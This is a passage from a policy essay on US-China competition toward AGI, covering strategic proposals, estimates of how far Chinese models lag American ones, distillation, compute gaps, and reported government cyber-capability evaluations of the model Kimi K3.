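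Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the advantage for an understanding with China. Since they all faced the same scenario, their differences came largely from their beliefs about AI. The push for a more aggressive response resembles the haste that Van Evera describes, though participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their decisions.

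Supporters of racing reply that speed can also reduce danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that the riskiest time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. But Miles Brundage, another contributor, says that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which would be hard for governments that think a few months' lead could decide everything.

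### Making the window less dangerous

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI however it unfolds, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. An attack would then achieve less, and falling behind would be less frightening. In the invented example, these measures lower the chance that a strike works and raise the share that a country keeps if its rival pulls ahead.

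Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual assurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also gather better intelligence and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If it comes in a sudden intelligence explosion, his plan will have much less time to work.

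These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether countries should protect their data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable, because a well-protected project could make a bid for dominance that nobody could stop. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want them protected so that nobody is tempted to attack. Protection makes a strike less likely to work, but it may also convince a rival that the leader is about to pull away, which would give the rival a reason to strike before the defenses are finished. This risk would be smaller if both countries strengthened their defenses at a similar pace.

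Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development addresses haste more directly, but he pairs it with keeping advanced chips from China. Beijing could therefore face the same loss of power, only later. The delay would give it more time to negotiate, but also to prepare an attack.

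## How fast AI leads erode, and whether they can be made to last

The disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is partly factual. They differ on how long an AI lead lasts and how much power a country can gain from it in that time. We now have a good deal of evidence on how long leads last, though most of it covers models that companies have released. Estimates of how much power a country can gain still depend heavily on assumptions.

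### Measuring the lag

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index. Epoch measures how far Chinese models lag by taking the best one on a given day and finding when the best American model was at about the same level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

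CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own data suggested about two months. The estimates differ mainly because they rely on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can tune their models for public tests and CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

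Other estimates compare scores instead of dates. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. It also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. These percentages depend on the scale of the test, and a small gap in scores can mean a long lag in time. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and scored about 5 percent below it on Epoch's index. But K2.6 had not matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier.

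Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in 2023–25. This doesn't show that China has almost halved its seven-month lag, because the open-weight analysis counts a follower as level if it beats the older model in just 5 percent of statistical resamples. If the follower's central score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

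It is unclear whether open models' lag is growing or shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

The argument became louder in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The new model beat the best American models available at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as resetting the race overnight. A blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the lag in several ways:

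| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, weighted toward coding and agent tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch's index, using each country's long-run trend | 6.1 months |
| Time for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counted from its April 2026 launch | about 11 months |

The last figure, 11 months, is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A lag is normally measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. But a leader deciding whether to hurry needs the forward measure, which can be longer if the leader has been speeding up. The forecast is based on trend lines, has a 90 percent range of about nine to 14 months, and assumes that both the Mythos score and the past trend are right.

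Mythos also shows a problem with measuring lags by public release dates. Anthropic's staff could use the model from February 2026, and the company did not offer it to the general public when it launched the model in April. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the real lag is longer than the published one.

The most recent estimates come from China, where Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the lag at two to three months in October. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated the same month that they were three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A lead of three to eight months fits most of the evidence for general capability. That is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted, and a six-month pause for safety could use up most or all of it.

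### How followers catch up

Followers save time because the leader has already shown what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, about four months later.

Followers also benefit as training becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how better algorithms let more developers afford to reach an existing level of capability, and let a developer with a given amount of computing power reach a higher one. The companies with the most computing power therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as others match their earlier ones.

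If the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves every eight months, it falls to one eighth after two years. One example suggests that progress has been at least this fast. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher, using about a sixth as much computing power by Epoch's estimates. Halving every eight months would give about the same reduction over 21 months, but for the same score.

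But efficiency alone doesn't explain how quickly China catches up. According to Parrack, the United States has about nine times China's computing power. At the same rate of halving, a developer with a ninth of the leader's computing power would need about 25 months to repeat the leader's result, much longer than the measured lags. One reason is that American companies divide their computing power among several labs, many experiments and millions of customers, so no single model gets all of it. Another is that Chinese companies learn from the American models.

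Developers who are behind catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from Alibaba. A developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then use it many times. Distillation can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

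On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had been doing this since at least late 2024, partly through resold access and bulk subscriptions. In July, Chinese officials had responded to a similar complaint by calling distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

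Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several, along with better engineering, data and model design. DeepSeek's researchers thought they were three to six months behind, and that this could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. By that rough estimate, distillation saves them three to six months, a large part of the gap, but they would still be less than a year behind without it.

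Computing power may be a more lasting advantage. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei's best chips also use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. The comparison between the two sites shows how hard it would be for China to match the largest American training runs using data centers inside China, though it doesn't give the ratio of the two countries' total computing power.

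Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting Nvidia chips abroad, but a US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Instead it released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. So the restrictions are slowing Chinese companies down but also giving them more reason to become efficient.

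If followers depend on the leader, a slowdown by the leader may shrink its lead less than expected. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, distinguish the capabilities that China develops itself from those it gets through American models, smuggled chips or espionage. They argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If half of China's progress depended on new American models, for example, China would gain about three months during a six-month American pause, instead of six. However, a follower that had been relying on the leader's old discoveries could still catch up for a while, and one that could steal unreleased models would be held back less by the pause.

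### From months to power

A lead in AI is useful to a government only if it can turn that lead into something else, such as stronger armed forces. Two hypothetical examples, both starting from a seven-month lag, show how much the speed of that conversion matters.

In the first case, a country needs 24 months to turn a new AI capability into military power, because it has to buy and test equipment, train people and change its plans. Its rival gets the same AI after seven months. If the rival works at the same speed, it is about 70 percent of the way through its own preparations when the leader finishes. The leader would then have the better force for seven months, against an opponent that had already spent 17 months studying the same technology. If the rival's armed forces needed only 17 months to adapt, both countries would be ready at the same time.

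The second example looks very different. Suppose automated research speeds up the leader's progress tenfold. In seven months it makes as much progress as it would have made in almost six years at the old pace. What happens next depends on when the rival automates its own research and how much computing power it has. The table shows the leader's advantage after one year, measured in months of progress at the old pace:

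| What the rival does | Leader's advantage after one year |
|---|---|
| Never automates its research | 115 months |
| Automates at once, but has the computing power to go only three times faster | 91 months |
| Reaches the same level after seven months, then goes ten times faster | 70 months |
| Automates at once and goes ten times faster | 7 months |

In the last row, seven months of progress at the old pace takes only three weeks at the new one. This effect led Kokotajlo to withdraw his argument. In the third row, the rival is always seven calendar months behind, but the difference in capability is ten times larger than before. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that the leader's advantage is steady. In the second row, the rival gets the methods immediately but still falls further behind each month because it can't run enough AI researchers. If that is realistic, chips matter even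 more than secrecy.

Nobody has shown that automation will speed up progress tenfold. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and if this continues for two or three more years, AI would be able to do work that takes people months or years. Anthropic's models have gained about 25 points a year on Epoch's index if Mythos is included, compared with about 14 for OpenAI and Moonshot. Those figures are consistent with AI helping to build better AI, but they are based on few models, and a lab can also improve faster because it has more chips or better researchers.

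Followers already have some of the same help. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's best public model at writing the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, work that speeds up many kinds of AI experiment. Chinese developers can also use American models as research assistants, which tilmanr and Schaeffer count among the capabilities China gets from the United States. The first row of the table, in which the rival never automates, therefore looks unlikely, and the second and third rows look more plausible.

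Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Running an army involves many open-ended tasks. If they are right, the first example is the better guide, and a lead of a few months gives a country little lasting power unless its institutions also adapt faster than its rival's.

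People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that sufficiently capable AI would help with the organizational work too. To finish before the rival had the same AI, the leader would have to cut the 24 months to less than seven, a speedup of about three and a half times. That seems possible for software and planning, but harder to imagine for building factories, testing weapons and training soldiers, at least until robots can do much of the physical work.

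Cyberattacks are the clearest exception, because they need no new factories and a model can carry out much of the work itself. The American lead is also larger here than general rankings suggest. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared K3 with leading American models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5.

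A months-long lead might therefore be worth more in cyberspace than in conventional war. But no one was defending the simulated network, so these results are weak evidence of whether an attacker could disable a prepared military. The lead is eroding here too. In June, the best open-weight model averaged 11 steps on the same network, and K3 later completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts.
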